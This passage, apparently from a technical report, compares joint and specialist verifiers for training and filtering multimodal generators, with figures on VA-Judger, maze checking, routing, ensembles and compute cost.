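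VA-Judger replaces the five rewards with one model that receives the prompt and two complete clips. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on fit to the prompt, consistency between video and audio, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence. Then it adds up the scores and picks a winner.

Its training shows how hard these judgments are. The developers first used 4,390 easy pairs, in which one generator was clearly better than the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched human choices on 80% of a sample of 200 easy pairs, but on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, where the same generator had made both clips. That is not far above guessing. The team therefore had people label all 9,146 hard pairs and mark which criteria had decided their choice. It kept Gemini's written reasoning only where the verdict and the scores on those criteria matched the human labels, which left 4,436 examples.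 A final stage of GRPO rewarded the model for choosing the right clip and for scoring it higher on the criteria people had marked.

The paper reports that VA-Judger matched human judgments more often than the separate metrics did, including on clips from five closed-source generators that were not in its training data. Training the generator LTX-2 with VA-Judger improved its scores on most automatic measures and in human preference, and gave better results than OmniNFT.

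Replacing OmniNFT's rewards with VA-Judger changes two things at once. One model now judges everything together, and it was trained on thousands of human choices about this kind of clip. To isolate the benefit of joint judging, a developer could fit weights for the five separate scores to the same human choices and measure how much of the gap remains. The algebra guarantees some gap for clips like the calm kite with the howling wind, but such clips may be rare.

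The argument for joint judging also does not justify a full generalist, because it only requires a verifier that takes in every medium of one output. It gives no reason for a verifier of video with sound to also judge captions, mazes or edited photographs.

### Tasks that a program can check

The case for separate verifiers is strongest for tasks where a program can check the answer with certainty. The script that generated ViVerBench's maze questions could determine whether each path crossed a wall. None of the nine general models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 answered more than 58.7% of these questions correctly, and neither did OmniVerifier. In the repair loop for mazes, the model being checked moves up, down, left or right, and a typical mistake is walking through a wall. A program with the maze's layout would catch every such move with very little computation. Training a vision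 model to check the moves makes sense only if the layout is available solely as a picture.

A policy model also can't exploit a program within the condition the program tests. Confident wording and rich colour don't change whether a move crosses a wall. But such conditions are usually only part of what the publisher wants, since a clip can last exactly five seconds and still look bad.

Some checks apply an exact rule to a learned model's estimate, which may be wrong. For example, to test whether a video follows its camera commands, DepthAnything3 estimates the camera's path from the frames, and a rule compares that path with the commands. On WorldReward's benchmark, this method agreed with people on 75.8% of pairs in game and anime styles but only 39.3% of pairs in artistic styles such as watercolour, close to the 33% expected from guessing. WorldReward agreed with people on 73.8% of the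 artistic pairs. There were only about 61 of these pairs, but a gap of 34 points is too large to be chance. A developer should therefore test a measuring tool on the publisher's own visual style before treating its output as fact.

### Combining verifiers

A publisher can combine a generalist verifier with specialist ones. The simplest way is to use a router, which sends each output to the verifier best suited to it. The publisher usually knows whether it is checking a caption or a picture, so the router can be a single line of code.

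The partial versions of Omni-Reward allow an estimate of how well routing between specialists would work. Suppose a router sends all text answers to the version trained on answers about images, and all generated media to the version trained on generated images and video. Averaged over the nine tasks of Omni-RewardBench with ties, the two specialists would score 64.4%, against 65.4% for the single model trained on everything. Most of that difference comes from generated audio, and over the other eight tasks the averages are 65.3% and 65.5%. The two specialists also trained on fewer pairs in total, about 243,000 instead of 317,000.

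Routing could also use verifiers from different developers. If HPSv2 judged the generated images, UnifiedReward the generated videos and Omni-Reward everything else, the nine-task average would rise from 65.4% to 66.7%. This gain overstates the benefit because each verifier was chosen by its result on the same test. A fair estimate would use half of the items to choose the verifiers and the other half to score them.

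Running several specialists takes more memory. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so four such specialists need 56 gigabytes. Small scorers like HPSv2 add much less. Routing mistakes can also lower accuracy. The Omni-Reward version trained on generated media is 26 points less accurate on text than the version meant for text, so misrouting 4% of the text pairs would lower accuracy on text by about one point. Scores from different specialists also have no common scale, so each specialist needs its own pass mark.

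Another option is to run the exact checks first and use a generalist for the rest. Suppose the publisher has 1,000 clips, and a program rejects 300 of them for the wrong length or resolution. A generalist that takes three seconds per clip then needs 35 minutes instead of 50, and it can't approve a clip that fails those checks.

This order works well for filtering, but it can remove the signal in training. If 90% of a generator's clips fail the exact check and every failure scores zero, then 43% of groups of eight contain only failures, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Giving failed clips partial credit based on the generalist's score solves that problem, but the generator may then learn to produce clips with prettier frames and the wrong length. A developer could start with partial credit and make the check strict once most clips pass it.

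A third possibility is to have an ensemble of verifiers judge the same output. If three verifiers are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. The gain will be smaller if they tend to make the same errors. Adding rewards together can also improve one quality while worsening another. Hong and colleagues, for example, added an artifact detector to HPS, which made pictures more realistic but less attractive.

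WorldReward gives separate verdicts on commands and appearance, and training on both gave better actions and better appearance than training on either alone. Training on the command verdict alone produced 52.7% correct actions and an HPSv3 score of 0.21, compared with 27.8% and 0.89 for the appearance verdict alone and 56.4% and 1.02 for both. The developers suggest that cleaner pictures make the camera's motion easier to recognize, which would explain why adding the appearance reward improved the action score.

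The number of judgments can affect compute more than the number of models does. WorldReward compares every pair of videos in a group, so a group of eight requires 28 comparisons, each with six images to read, though each comparison yields both verdicts. Two separate scorers that rate videos one at a time, as in WorldCompass, need 16 ratings. An ensemble of three pairwise judges would need 84 comparisons for the same group. For a publisher choosing one picture for a page, the added compute is trivial, and the extra judges are probably worth having. In a training run with thousands of groups, it may be more efficient to train on one verifier and keep the others for testing, where their independence is also more useful.
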